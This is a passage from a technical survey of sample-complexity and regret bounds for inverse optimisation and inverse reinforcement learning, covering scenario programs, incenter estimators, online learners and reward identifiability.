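Another of their cases shows that d is not always the right count. A shopper with *Leontief* utility wants goods in fixed proportions, like cups and saucers. A single purchase reveals all d unknown proportions, so the number of purchases needed does not grow with d. The number of parameters limits how much the learner might have to find out, but how fast it learns also depends on how much each choice reveals. A choice of exact quantities can reveal much more than a choice between two roads.

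### Demonstrations as random constraints

Fatemi and colleagues remove the logarithm by treating inverse optimisation as a *scenario program*. Scenario programs come from the design of systems that must work under uncertain conditions. An engineer wants a design that meets some requirement under nearly all conditions, but has only a sample of those conditions. So the engineer picks the cheapest design that meets the requirement under every condition in the sample, and asks how often that design will fail the requirement under a new condition.

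The values of θ that fit a given demonstration form a convex set, so when contexts are random, each demonstration imposes a random convex constraint on θ. Before seeing any data, the learner chooses a convex function J, which corresponds to the engineer's cost, and a closed convex set Θ of allowed weights, which sets the scale. It then reports the θ in Θ that minimises J subject to all T constraints. The probability that this θ violates the constraint from a fresh context is the set-level mismatch.

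A short proof bounds the average size of this mismatch by leaving out one demonstration at a time. Suppose there are T + 1 demonstrations, and one picked at random is hidden from the learner. The learner makes an error if the objective it computes from the other T rejects the expert's action in the hidden one. Since all T + 1 come from the same distribution, the probability of an error equals the expected number of demonstrations that would cause an error if hidden, divided by T + 1. It remains to show that this number is never more than d.

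Let θ̂ be the solution with all T + 1 constraints, and suppose hiding demonstration i causes an error. Then the solution without constraint i violates that constraint. But θ̂ satisfies it, so removing constraint i changes the solution. A constraint whose removal changes the solution is called a *support constraint*.

Now let B be the set of all θ in Θ with a lower value of J than θ̂ has. B is convex, and no point of B satisfies all the constraints, since otherwise θ̂ would not be optimal. Helly's theorem says that if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them already have no point in common. This smaller collection must include B, because θ̂ belongs to all the other sets. So it contains at most d constraints, and these are enough to exclude everything better than θ̂. If we remove any other constraint, θ̂ is still optimal, and since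 the optimiser is unique, the solution does not change. There are therefore at most d support constraints, and

expected set-level mismatch ≤ d/(T + 1).

The number of actions does not matter because the K − 1 inequalities from one demonstration count as a single convex constraint. There can even be infinitely many actions.

If the driver's weight on a dollar is fixed at 1, the value v of a minute is the only unknown. When each trip offers one free road and one toll road, a learner that always reports the lowest consistent v reports the highest price per minute saved that the driver has ever paid, or zero if the driver has never paid. It errs on a new trip only if the driver pays a higher price per minute saved than on all T earlier trips. At most one of the T + 1 trips can have a price paid that is higher than on all the others, so the chance that it is the newest is at most 1/(T + 1).

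### Why the rule has to be fixed in advance

The proof requires a unique optimiser and a learner that applies the same J to every subset of the data. J can be any strictly convex function that grows without limit in every direction, such as the squared length of θ.

This requirement excludes some sensible rules, such as reporting the midpoint of the driver's interval, which does not minimise any fixed J over v. If the interval runs from 0 to 1, the midpoint is 0.5. If a new demonstration raises the lower end to 0.4, the midpoint moves to 0.7, even though 0.5 is still in the interval. A learner with a fixed J and a unique optimiser would have stayed at 0.5. The leave-one-out argument still applies to the midpoint, but the answer depends on two trips, the one with the highest toll paid and the one with the lowest toll refused, so the bound is 2/(T + 1).

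With more unknown weights the difference can be larger. The consistency set then has many sides, each of which may come from a different demonstration. Leaving out one of these demonstrations adds a sliver to the set. A rule that picks any consistent point could choose one in the new sliver each time, and so err on every demonstration that contributes a side. Minimising a fixed convex J prevents this, because at most d of the slivers contain a point with a lower value of J than θ̂. The scenario bound therefore applies only to the estimator that minimises J, unlike the VC bound, which is not limited to one estimator.

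### From an average to a guarantee

A bound on the average could conceal a small chance of a very bad sample. Applying Markov's inequality to it would give a mismatch of at most about d/(δT) with probability 1 − δ, which for δ = 0.05 is twenty times the average. Campi and Garatti (2008) proved something much stronger for scenario programs in general:

P(mismatch above ε) ≤ Σ C(T,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(T−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

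The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d heads in T tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

Margellos and colleagues explain this formula in terms of compression. Suppose that every sample has exactly d support constraints, which determine the solution by themselves. Pick any d demonstrations, and let V be the mismatch of the objective that they determine. They are the support constraints of the whole sample exactly when the other T − d demonstrations all agree with this objective, and given V, that has probability (1 − V)^(T−d). There are C(T,d) possible picks and exactly one of them is right, so

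C(T,d) · E[(1 − V)^(T−d)] = 1.

This equation holds for every T ≥ d, and the only distribution of V that satisfies it for all these T is P(V ≤ α) = α^d, regardless of how the contexts are distributed. The chance that the final mismatch exceeds ε is C(T,d) times the integral of (1 − V)^(T−d) over V > ε under this distribution, which equals the binomial sum. When a problem has fewer support constraints, the sum is still an upper bound on this chance.

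The derivation also shows where the logarithm in the compression bound came from. That bound adds up the failure probabilities of all C(T,d) subsets, assuming the worst case for each, an error just above ε. Here only one subset can be the right one, so the subsets' probabilities of being right must add up to 1, which limits how often a bad subset can pass the test.

Fatemi and colleagues turn the binomial sum into an explicit formula with a standard Chernoff bound on coin tosses. If T is at least 2(d + ln(1/δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

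set-level mismatch ≤ 2(d + ln(1/δ))/T.

With 10 unknown weights and 300 demonstrations, the average mismatch is at most 10/301, or 3.3 per cent. Solving the binomial formula numerically gives a limit of about 5.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the explicit formula gives 8.7 per cent. For the shopper with ten goods, 520 purchases are enough, whereas the pairwise argument required some 15,000. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

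### An earlier use of the same theorem

I don't think Fatemi and colleagues are right to describe the scenario view as new to inverse optimisation. *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, 2013) had already applied Campi and Garatti's theorem to a more general problem.

They study systems in equilibrium, such as road traffic in which no driver can save time by switching routes. They describe an equilibrium by a *variational inequality*. Given a function f and a set F of feasible points, a point x* in F solves the inequality if ⟨f(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in F. If f is the gradient of a convex cost and F is convex, this is the condition for x* to minimise the cost over F, so inverse optimisation with convex costs is a special case. A finite list of actions with a linear score also fits if we replace the list with the convex hull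 of its feature vectors, because the best score is the same on both.

Bertsimas and colleagues choose θ to minimise z, the largest violation of the inequality in the sample. They prove that a new observation will then be an equilibrium to within z, except with probability ε, and they use the binomial sum to bound the chance of drawing a sample for which this guarantee fails. The sum has one more term than in Fatemi and colleagues' version because the program also has to choose z. When the expert is perfectly optimal and the model is correct, z is zero, so "an equilibrium to within z" means "exactly optimal under the learned objective". The theorem then bounds set-level mismatch, with d + 1 in place of d.

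The paper even bounds the error in the predicted decision. If the learned cost is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least some γ > 0, the predicted decision lies within √(z/γ) of the observed one, so the two coincide when z = 0. Fatemi and colleagues cite the paper, but only for its loss function.

So the d/T rate for set-level mismatch dates from at least 2013. But strong convexity rules out linear scores, which have no curvature and can leave actions tied. Fatemi and colleagues add a guarantee about the action itself for those scores.

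### A criterion that always picks a tie

In the example with actions in a square, the weights (1, 0, 0) fit every sample but leave the action's second coordinate undetermined. A very ordinary choice of J selects this objective every time.

The features there are a₁, a₂ and s·a₂, and the expert's weights are (1, −1, 2). Suppose the modeller fixes the scale by setting the first weight to 1, and takes J to be the squared length of θ. A demonstration in context 0, where the expert chooses (1, −1), requires θ₂ ≤ 0. A demonstration in context 1, where the expert chooses (1, 1), requires θ₂ + θ₃ ≥ 0. The vector (1, 0, 0) meets both requirements, and every other vector with first weight 1 is longer. The scenario program therefore returns (1, 0, 0) for every sample, whatever its size.

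All the conditions of the theorem hold here. The optimiser is unique, the expert never faces a tie, and the set-level mismatch is zero, which is within the bound. But more data will never help, because the learned objective is indifferent about a₂ in both contexts.

### Requiring the expert's action to win by a margin

The remedy is to ask for more than consistency. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues proposed the *incenter* of the consistency set, which is the direction inside the cone that makes the largest possible angle with the cone's boundary. To compute it, they minimise ‖θ‖ subject to

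⟨θ, ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a*)⟩ ≤ −‖ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a*)‖ for every available action a,

for each demonstration (s,a*). The plain consistency constraint has 0 on the right. Here the expert's action must win by at least the distance between the two feature vectors, so a rival that differs more from the expert's action has to lose by more. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that, among all consistent directions, the incenter can withstand the largest disturbance to the (normalised) difference vectors before some rival draws level.

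The weights (1, 0, 0) now fail because they violate the constraint comparing the expert's choice in context 0, (1, −1), with the rival action (1, 1). The features of the two actions differ by (0, 2, 0), so the left-hand side of the constraint is 0, while the right-hand side is −2.

Checking the constraint for every action in the square shows that a demonstration in context 0 requires θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ −1, and one in context 1 requires θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ + θ₃ ≥ √2. The estimator instead returns the shortest vector that meets all of these constraints, (1, −1, 1 + √2), or about (1, −1, 2.41), which is close to the expert's (1, −1, 2). Under these weights, the expert's action is the only greedy one in both contexts. The learner can still go wrong if every demonstration comes from the same context, but with ten demonstrations the chance of that is 1 in 512.

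Fatemi and colleagues use this constraint with a general convex J. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the expert's action is the *only* greedy action under the learned objective, except on at most a fraction ε of fresh contexts. The permitted ε is the same as before, so ε = 2(d + ln(1/δ))/T is enough.

The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed demonstration, each inequality in the incenter constraint is linear in θ, so together they define a convex set. The learner is therefore again solving a scenario program, and Campi and Garatti's theorem bounds the probability that a fresh context violates the constraint.

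Now take a fresh context in which the constraint holds, and any action a other than the expert's a*. Because the expert's best action is unique, a scores strictly less than a* under θ*. The two actions must therefore have different features, so ‖ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a*)‖ is positive, and the constraint says that a also scores strictly less than a* under the learned θ. This is true of every alternative, so a* is the unique greedy action. Action-level mismatch can then occur only where the constraint fails. (It need not occur there, since an action can win by less than the required margin and still win.)

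The margin also removes the need to assume that the modeller knows in advance which half of the weight space contains θ*. The all-zero objective gives every action a margin of zero, so it violates the constraint. The program therefore needs no set Θ to exclude it, and the learner can search the whole space.

In exchange, the scale of θ becomes another unknown in the program. For the driver's two demonstrations, which left v between 40 and 60 cents a minute, the shortest vector that satisfies the constraint is about (5.56, 11.22), which gives v as 49.6 cents a minute. This is nearly the midpoint, which no fixed J could produce when v was the only unknown. The program now has two unknowns, so the bound on its average mismatch is 2/(T + 1), the same as for the midpoint.

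### A fixed margin or a scaled one

The support vector machine of Balcan and colleagues also makes the expert's action score better than the alternatives by a margin, but the margin is always 1, however much the actions differ. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues treat both methods as versions of one program, in which the modeller chooses how to measure the distance between two actions. Setting the distance to 0 for identical actions and 1 for all others gives the fixed margin.

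For the driver, the fixed margin gives the weights (0.5, 1), or exactly 50 cents a minute. At that value, the chosen route beats the free route by $1 on the first morning, and the free route beats the toll road by $1 on the second day, so the two closest comparisons have equal margins. The incenter instead makes these margins proportional to the size of the difference in features. That difference is slightly larger in the second comparison (ten minutes and $6, against ten minutes and $4), so its margin is slightly larger too, about $1.04 against 96 cents.

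With finite lists of actions, the guarantee is the same for both. The proof used only two properties of the margin: the constraint is convex in θ, and it makes every rival score strictly less. The fixed margin has both properties, and the shortest vector that satisfies it is unique, so the bound without the logarithm also holds for the support vector machine. Fatemi and colleagues' result does improve on Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's sample size, as they say, but the improvement comes from the analysis, since the older estimator already meets the same bound.

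The difference between the two margins matters when the list of actions is infinite. In the square, some actions are arbitrarily close to the expert's (1, −1), so their scores under any given θ are arbitrarily close to the expert's score. No θ can make (1, −1) beat all of them by 1, so the support vector machine has no solution. Balcan and colleagues avoid this by comparing only finitely many bundles. A scaled margin shrinks with the distance between actions, so the incenter program can handle the whole square.

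### When the consistency set has no interior

Even a scaled margin is not always attainable, because the incenter program has a solution exactly when the consistency set has an interior. To see why an interior is enough, suppose the set contains a ball of radius r around some θ. If we move θ a distance r in the direction of ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a*), it stays in the set, so the expert's action a* still scores at least as well as a. At the original θ, a* must therefore outscore a by at least r‖ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a*)‖. Dividing θ by r makes this margin at least ‖ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,a*)‖, as required.

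When the lists are finite, such a ball around θ* always exists, because finitely many strict inequalities still hold after a small enough change in the weights. For infinite lists, Fatemi and colleagues have to assume that the interior exists.

The assumption can fail even when learning is very easy. Suppose the actions are the points of a disc of radius 1 and the features are the two coordinates. The expert's best action is the point on the rim in the direction of θ*, so a single demonstration reveals that direction exactly. The consistency set is then a ray, which has no interior. The incenter program requires the expert's action to beat each alternative by a margin proportional to the distance between them, but it beats nearby points on the rim only by an amount proportional to the square of that distance. The incenter program therefore has no solution, although the plain scenario program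 finds the right direction after one demonstration and never produces a tie.

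## The view that no probability distribution is needed

The guarantees so far assume that contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Real records often violate this assumption. For example, a driver's trips change when a bridge closes, and a hospital's patients change with the season. *Online inverse linear optimisation* drops the assumption and lets an adversary choose every context. Without a distribution, the probability of a mismatch on a new context is undefined, so the theory instead bounds the total regret over the whole sequence of choices.

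In each round, the adversary picks a set of available actions based on everything that has happened so far. The learner recommends one of them, sees which one the expert chose, and updates its estimate. The expert's weights θ* never change. Both θ* and the feature vectors lie in a ball of radius 1, so the loss from any single recommendation is at most 2. Bärmann, Martin and colleagues first presented this setup in 2017 and used it in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (2020).

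### Counting mistakes and pricing them

An adversary can make the learner err in every round, so no bound on the number of mistakes is possible in general. Suppose that the driver values a minute at somewhere between $0 and $1, and that each trip offers to save one minute for a toll. The first toll is 50 cents. If the learner recommends paying, the adversary settles on a driver who values a minute at less than 50 cents and so refuses, and the next toll is 25 cents. If the learner recommends refusing, the driver pays, and the next toll is 75 cents. The toll is always the midpoint of the values that remain possible, so some driver always does the opposite of what the learner recommends. (If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out all of this in advance and fix v* before the first trip.)

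The first of these mistakes costs at most 50 cents, the second at most 25 and the third at most 12.5. The limit keeps halving, so even infinitely many mistakes cost no more than $1 in total.

If every mistake adds at least a fixed amount Δ to the regret, dividing a bound on total regret by Δ gives a bound on the number of mistakes. Bärmann and colleagues note that this holds for bundles of yes/no decisions when the expert's weights are rational, because two bundles with different scores then differ by at least a fixed amount. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that a learner can make only finitely many mistakes when the actions are bounded integer vectors, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the expert's best action is unique. Without a minimum regret per mistake, a learner can make infinitely many mistakes even if its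 total regret is bounded.

### From choices to cutting planes

Most of the algorithms for this problem hold an estimate θₜ of the expert's weights before they see the available actions, and then recommend a greedy action under it. Learners of this kind are called *proper*. Let δ be the features of the expert's action minus the features of the learner's. The expert's action is best under θ*, so ⟨θ*, δ⟩ ≥ 0. The learner's action is best under θₜ, so ⟨θₜ, δ⟩ ≤ 0. Subtracting gives

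⟨θ* − θₜ, δ⟩ ≥ ⟨θ*, δ⟩ = the regret of this round.

The expert's weights, θ*, lie on the side of the hyperplane towards which δ points, where the hyperplane passes through θₜ and is perpendicular to δ. The regret is at most the distance from this hyperplane to θ* multiplied by the length of δ, which is at most 2.

Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) used this observation to turn the problem into a *cutting-plane game*. In each round, the learner chooses a point. The adversary sees the point and replies with a unit vector v pointing towards the side of it where θ* lies. The learner's loss r is the distance from its point to θ* measured along v. Total regret is at most twice the total loss in this game. The learner can keep its total loss low without its points ever coming close to θ*, as long as the adversary can't find many directions in which they are far from θ*.

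A sample-consistent estimator, which may name any point in the consistency set, can do badly against an adversary. In the example with actions in a square, a learner who uses the consistent weights (1, 0, 0) and breaks ties in favour of (1, 1) loses 2 units by the expert's unscaled weights every time context 0 comes up, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Choosing a central point doesn't necessarily help. As Fatemi and colleagues recount, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel proved that a rule based on the circumcentre of the consistency set can also have regret proportional to T.

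### From √T to √d

Bärmann and colleagues used online gradient descent. After each round, the learner moves its estimate a short step in the direction of δ, away from the features of its own recommendation and towards those of the expert's choice. If the estimate leaves the ball, the learner returns it to the nearest point inside. With steps that shrink like 1/√t, their theorem bounds total regret by 6√T when weights and features lie in the unit ball. The average regret therefore goes to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing.

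Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) reduced the growth to d⁴ log T. Gollapudi and colleagues then reached d log T with a learner that outputs a regularised centre of gravity of the region that could still contain θ*. They also gave a bound that doesn't grow with T but is exponential in d log d. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) obtained d log T with much less computation.

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) removed the logarithm by proving a bound of order d for every horizon. The method measures regret as a fraction of the largest possible regret and counts mistakes separately at each level 2⁻ʲ. For each level, it uses a finite list of candidate objectives, fine enough that one of them is close to θ*. Each candidate defines a test, which an action passes if it is nearly optimal under that candidate. The learner weights the tests from all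 levels and recommends the action whose passed tests have the largest total weight. After seeing the expert's choice, the learner deletes every test that the expert's action fails, and doubles the weight of every test that the expert's action passes but its own recommendation fails.

The total weight of the tests never increases. The learner's action received at least as many weighted votes as the expert's, so the deleted tests weigh at least as much as the doubled ones did. But the test belonging to the candidate close to θ* survives every round, and it doubles whenever the regret exceeds 2⁻ʲ. It can't double for ever without exceeding the total. The number of mistakes that cost more than 2⁻ʲ is therefore at most

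log₂(number of candidates at level j) + j.

With d weights, at most about d(j + 2.6) + j mistakes can each have a loss greater than 2^−j of the maximum. For ten weights, at most 36 mistakes have a loss greater than half the maximum, and at most 135 have a loss greater than a thousandth of it. Each halving of the threshold raises this limit by about d, so the total loss is at most of order d, even though the limit on the number of mistakes keeps growing as the threshold shrinks.

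Dewasurendra's learner has two drawbacks. The number of tests grows like T raised to a power of order d, and the recommended action need not be optimal under any single objective, so the learner does not identify what the expert is optimising. A month later, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed both drawbacks with a proper learner whose total regret is below 21d.

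No learner can guarantee a total loss below √d. Suppose that round i offers two actions, one with features eᵢ (a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere) and the other with features −eᵢ. Let each weight in θ* be 1/√d or −1/√d, decided by a coin toss. The better action in round i depends only on the sign of the i-th weight, and earlier rounds give no information about it, so every learner errs with probability one half. Each mistake adds 2/√d to the loss, so the expected total over d rounds is √d. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues proved a lower bound of this form.

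Sakaue's *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) matched it with a randomised learner whose expected regret is at most 2²¹√d. The constant is about two million, so the bound of Cai and colleagues is smaller unless there are more than ten billion features. Sakaue's learner is improper, and he had no polynomial bound on its running time. In October, Gupta and colleagues achieved total regret below 13√d with a proper, deterministic learner that runs in polynomial time. Their bound is smaller than the gradient-descent bound once T exceeds about five times d. AI systems built on Google's Gemini models found the main proofs in their paper and in that of Cai and colleagues.

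The √d comes from letting θ* be anywhere in the unit ball. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) extends the method of Gupta and colleagues to other sets of weights. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the bound falls to order log(d + 1).

### Why the learner revokes earlier updates

The learner of Gupta and colleagues is easiest to understand as a repair of gradient descent. In the cutting-plane game, a step of length α in the direction v changes the squared distance from the estimate to θ* by

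−2αr + α².

The first term is the learner's progress, which is proportional to the loss r. The second is a penalty for taking a step, which applies even when r is tiny. Over T rounds these penalties add up to α²T, and balancing them against the progress gives the √T.

A *variable-metric* method takes shorter steps in directions the learner has already explored. It keeps a matrix H, initially the identity, and measures squared distances as xᵀHx. After each round it *stretches* the metric along v by adding a multiple of vvᵀ to H. The estimate moves by αH⁻¹v, so steps along stretched directions are short, and the squared length of a step, measured with H, falls from α² to α²s², where s² = vᵀH⁻¹v.

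Cai and colleagues show in one dimension that the total loss depends on how fast H grows. If H grows by the same amount each round, it is proportional to t, so s² is proportional to 1/t and the sum of the losses over T rounds grows as log T. If H instead grows each round by a multiple of its own square root, it is proportional to t², so s² is proportional to 1/t² and the losses have a finite sum.

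Stretching has the drawback of increasing the estimate's measured distance from θ* along v, even though the estimate hasn't moved. In the method of Cai and colleagues, every stretch is permanent, so each must be light, with a weight of order 1/d. Light stretches shorten the steps slowly, and the method's bound on the sum of all the s² is 24d².

Heavier stretches would shorten the steps faster, but the estimate could get stuck if they were permanent. Suppose there are 100 features, θ* = (1, 0, …, 0), and the adversary always replies with the direction of the first coordinate. With the weights Gupta and colleagues use, each permanent stretch would make the next step 8/9 as long as the last. The steps would add up to at most 0.3, so the learner would lose at least 0.7 in every round.

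Gupta and colleagues therefore make the stretches temporary. Each stretch comes with a slab, the set of points less than 4αs² along v from where the learner made the stretch. When the estimate reaches the edge of the slab, the learner removes the stretch from H and continues in the direction the new metric gives. The estimate can change direction several times in a single round.

To see what this achieves, let u be the distance along v from the place of the stretch to θ*. Adding a stretch of weight γ raises the squared distance to θ* by γu². If the estimate has moved by Δ along v when the learner revokes the stretch, the squared distance falls again by γ(u − Δ)². The net charge is

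γu² − γ(u − Δ)² = 2γΔu − γΔ².

The quadratic term in u has cancelled. When the estimate is far from θ*, that term would outweigh the progress 2αr, which is only linear. Gupta and colleagues set γ = 1/(8s²), which makes γ times the half-width of the slab equal to α/2. The part of the net charge that is linear in u therefore uses up at most about half the progress, and the −γΔ² term offsets the loss from the step. Revoking earlier would make −γΔ² too small, and revoking later would make the linear part too large, so the learner has to stop exactly at the edge.

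Stretches that the learner never revokes don't get this refund, but the sum of their s² is at most 9d. Putting everything together gives

α · (total loss) ≤ 1 + (81/8)dα².

With α = 1/(3√d), the right-hand side is 17/8, so the total loss is at most 6.4√d. Converting from the cutting-plane game back to inverse optimisation doubles this bound, so the total regret is below 13√d.

The learner never computes the consistency set, and its estimates need not lie in it. Choices the expert has already made may not be optimal under the learner's current objective.

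### Back to random contexts

A bound that holds for every sequence also holds for random ones, and it yields a guarantee for fresh contexts. Run the learner once through T independent demonstrations and keep its estimates θ₁, …, θ_T. Each θₜ depends only on the demonstrations before round t, so the context of round t is a fresh context for it. The expected regret in round t is therefore the expected regret of θₜ on a new case. These T expectations add up to less than 13√d. If the learner picks one of the T estimates uniformly at random and uses it from then on,

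expected regret on a fresh context < 13√d/T.

The incenter estimator's expected mismatch is at most d/(T + 1), and a mismatch causes regret of at most 2, so its expected regret is at most 2d/(T + 1). With 10 features and 300 demonstrations, this bound is 0.07, while the online bound for the randomly chosen estimate is 0.14. With 100 features, the bounds are 0.66 and 0.43. The online bound becomes smaller at around 42 features. It also covers cases such as the disc of actions, for which the incenter program has no solution.

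The random choice among the estimates matters because the argument bounds the average of their regrets, not the regret of the last estimate or of their average. Bärmann and colleagues prove a guarantee of order 1/√T for the averaged objective, but it bounds how far the expert's action falls short of the best one under the learned objective rather than the true one. The all-zero objective, which makes every action equally good, has no such shortfall. In one of their experiments, a learner watched 100 purchases by shoppers choosing among 1,000 goods, then received no further feedback. On later purchases, the last estimate did nearly as well as the true objective, while the average of all 100 estimates did much worse.

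This guarantee is also weaker than a PAC guarantee because it bounds only an expectation. Markov's inequality then gives only a bound of 13√d/(δT) with probability 1 − δ. Dewasurendra states a high-probability bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/T for his own learner.

### Whether random contexts are as hard as an adversary

Fatemi and colleagues also study total regret, but with random contexts and a learner that recomputes the incenter estimator before each round. Since the estimator's expected mismatch in round t is at most d/t, and each mistake adds a bounded amount of regret, the expected total regret is at most of order d log T. For another class of estimators, they prove a lower bound of d log((T + 1)/(d + 1)). Both results match the d log T bounds that Gollapudi and colleagues, and Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, had proved for adversarial contexts. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that,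 for the estimators they study, random contexts are "effectively adversarial".

That was in May 2026, and the √d bound has since improved on the results used for comparison. It also covers random contexts, so some learner's total regret always stays below 13√d. This seems to conflict with the result that random contexts can force a regret of d log T.

They can force it only on certain estimators. The lower bound concerns learners who report the consistent objective that lies furthest in some direction fixed in advance. In the example behind it, a context is a random direction s in d dimensions, an action is a number a between −1 and 1, and an objective θ gives it the score

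−2|a| + a + a⟨s, θ⟩.

The expert has θ = 0 and always chooses a = 0. A candidate θ errs when ⟨s, θ⟩ is above 1 or below −3. Each demonstration rules out the candidates that err on it, which leaves a many-sided region around zero. The furthest point in a given direction is a corner of this region, where the constraints from d demonstrations meet. All d of them are support constraints, so the expected mismatch is exactly d/(T + 1), the largest value the scenario bound allows. Each mistake adds at least 1 to the regret, so the total reaches d log T.

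Gupta and colleagues' learner would do better on the same contexts. This problem has d + 1 weights, including the one that Fatemi and colleagues fix at 1, and feature vectors of length up to √10, so the learner's total regret stays below 41√(d + 1). For d = 100 that bound is about 413, and the regret of the corner-seeking estimators must exceed it after about 6,300 rounds.

The lower bound does not hold even for the incenter estimator. Suppose the estimator minimises squared length, and let θ₁ be the weight on the −2|a| + a part. In this example, a single demonstration gives the margin constraints θ₁ − ⟨s, θ⟩ ≥ √2 and 3θ₁ + ⟨s, θ⟩ ≥ √10, which imply that θ₁ is at least 1.14. The choice θ₁ = √2, θ = 0 always satisfies them, so the solution has squared length at most 2, and θ has length at most 0.84. The learner errs only if ⟨s, θ⟩ reaches θ₁ or −3θ₁, so the incenter estimator never makes another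 mistake in this example after one demonstration. Fatemi and colleagues' upper bound for it may be far from tight, since the bound treats every mistake as the worst possible one.

A second apparent conflict is that Fatemi and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a mismatch below order d/T, whereas the expected regret can be as low as order √d/T. Both are possible because each mistake may add only a little regret. Suppose again that there are d contexts, each offering a pair of actions with features eᵢ and −eᵢ, and that each context occurs with probability 1/T. The rest of the time there is only one action, so no mistake is possible. After T demonstrations, a given pair is still unseen with probability about 37 per cent, and on an unseen pair the learner can only guess. The mismatch is therefore at least about 0.18d/T. Each mistake adds 2/√d to the regret, so the regret of every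 learner is at least about 0.37√d/T, and this bound can be attained here. The rate in the conversion from online regret is therefore the best possible, apart from the constant.

Mistakes can also become cheaper as the learner improves. Suppose the driver values a minute at 50 cents, and each trip offers to save one minute for a toll drawn uniformly between $0 and $1. Consider again the learner who always reports the highest toll the driver has paid, and whose chance of a mistake after t trips is about 1/(t + 1). The expected number of mistakes grows like the logarithm of the number of trips, reaching about 14 after a million. But when the learner errs, the toll lies between its estimate and the true value, so the mistake costs less than the gap between them. The expected regret of the next trip is at most 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)) dollars, so the total expected regret never exceeds $1, however many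 trips there are.

The conclusion of Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless holds in another form. If each round presents one of the d pairs of actions, drawn uniformly at random, and the rounds continue until every pair has appeared, any learner loses 1/√d on average the first time it sees each pair. The expected total loss is therefore again at least √d. This means that the best learners can lose as much with random contexts as with adversarial ones, up to a constant factor, but this loss is of order √d and does not grow with T.

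## The view that predicting choices is not recovering the reward

The guarantees so far apply to the actions a learner takes. Some people want the objective itself, either to optimise it in situations the expert never faced or to find out what the expert values. They object that a learned objective can predict the expert's choice in every familiar situation and still be wrong.

Suppose the same driver is in a city where every toll costs either less than 30 cents or more than 70 cents per minute saved. A driver who values a minute at 45 cents makes the same choices there as one who values it at 55, paying the cheaper tolls and refusing the more expensive ones. If the true value is 45 cents and the learner estimates 55, the mismatch is zero, and more trips under these tolls will provide no evidence against the estimate. If the city then introduces a toll of 50 cents per minute saved, the learner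 predicts that the driver will pay, but the driver refuses every time. The PAC bound still holds because it covers only contexts from the distribution that produced the demonstrations, which included no such toll.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. People's decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern fitted under the old policy may not hold under the new one. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give this as their reason for wanting to recover the specific reward an agent faces, not just one that reproduces its behaviour.

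Other uses involve no prediction. If a new bridge would save drivers ten million minutes a year, a planner needs to know whether that time is worth $4.5 million or $5.5 million. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) note that a learner who only has to act well can stop studying a state once it knows which action is better there, but a scientist who wants to know what motivates a mouse in a maze may need to continue. Their PAC guarantee is for the learner's policy.

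A bound on the error in the weights would serve both goals. With δ again standing for the features of the expert's action minus those of the learner's, the inequality behind the cutting-plane game gives

regret ≤ ⟨θ* − θ̂, δ⟩ ≤ ‖θ* − θ̂‖ · ‖δ‖

for a learner who takes a greedy action under θ̂. This holds in every context, whether or not anything like it appeared in the data. If the estimate of the driver's value of time is off by 10 cents, the learner can never lose more than 10 cents for each minute by which the two routes differ, whatever the tolls.

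### What a single choice reveals

Whether the learner can get such a bound depends on the menus. Suppose there are two features and K available actions, evenly spaced around a circle. The expert takes the action whose direction is closest to that of θ*, so the choice confines θ* to a wedge of 360/K degrees. The wedge is 120 degrees wide with three actions and one degree wide with 360. With the full disc of actions, on which the incenter program failed, the expert's choice determines the direction of θ* exactly.

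If the same three actions come up every day, the learner can predict perfectly after one demonstration but can never narrow the direction of θ* beyond that wedge. This menu makes prediction easiest but is the least informative about θ*. Rotating the menu from day to day would make prediction harder, but each new angle could narrow the wedge.

The tolls that reveal the most about the driver's v are the ones the adversary chose in the online problem, at the midpoint of the values still possible. After the first two demonstrations, v lay between 40 and 60 cents, and ten such tolls would narrow that interval to a fiftieth of a cent. These tolls increase a learner's regret, but an experimenter who wanted to know v would choose them deliberately.

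### Rewards that behave alike in one environment

In inverse reinforcement learning, an action also moves the agent to a new state. An *environment* here means the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell for the case where the reward depends only on the state. Write R for the vector of rewards, P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π for the same matrix when the agent follows the policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when

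(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the agent's expected total discounted reward from each state under π. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares the expected value of the next state under the expert's action with that under action a. The inequalities are linear in R, so the rewards that explain a policy form a cone, as the weights did for single choices, and the cone again includes the all-zero reward.

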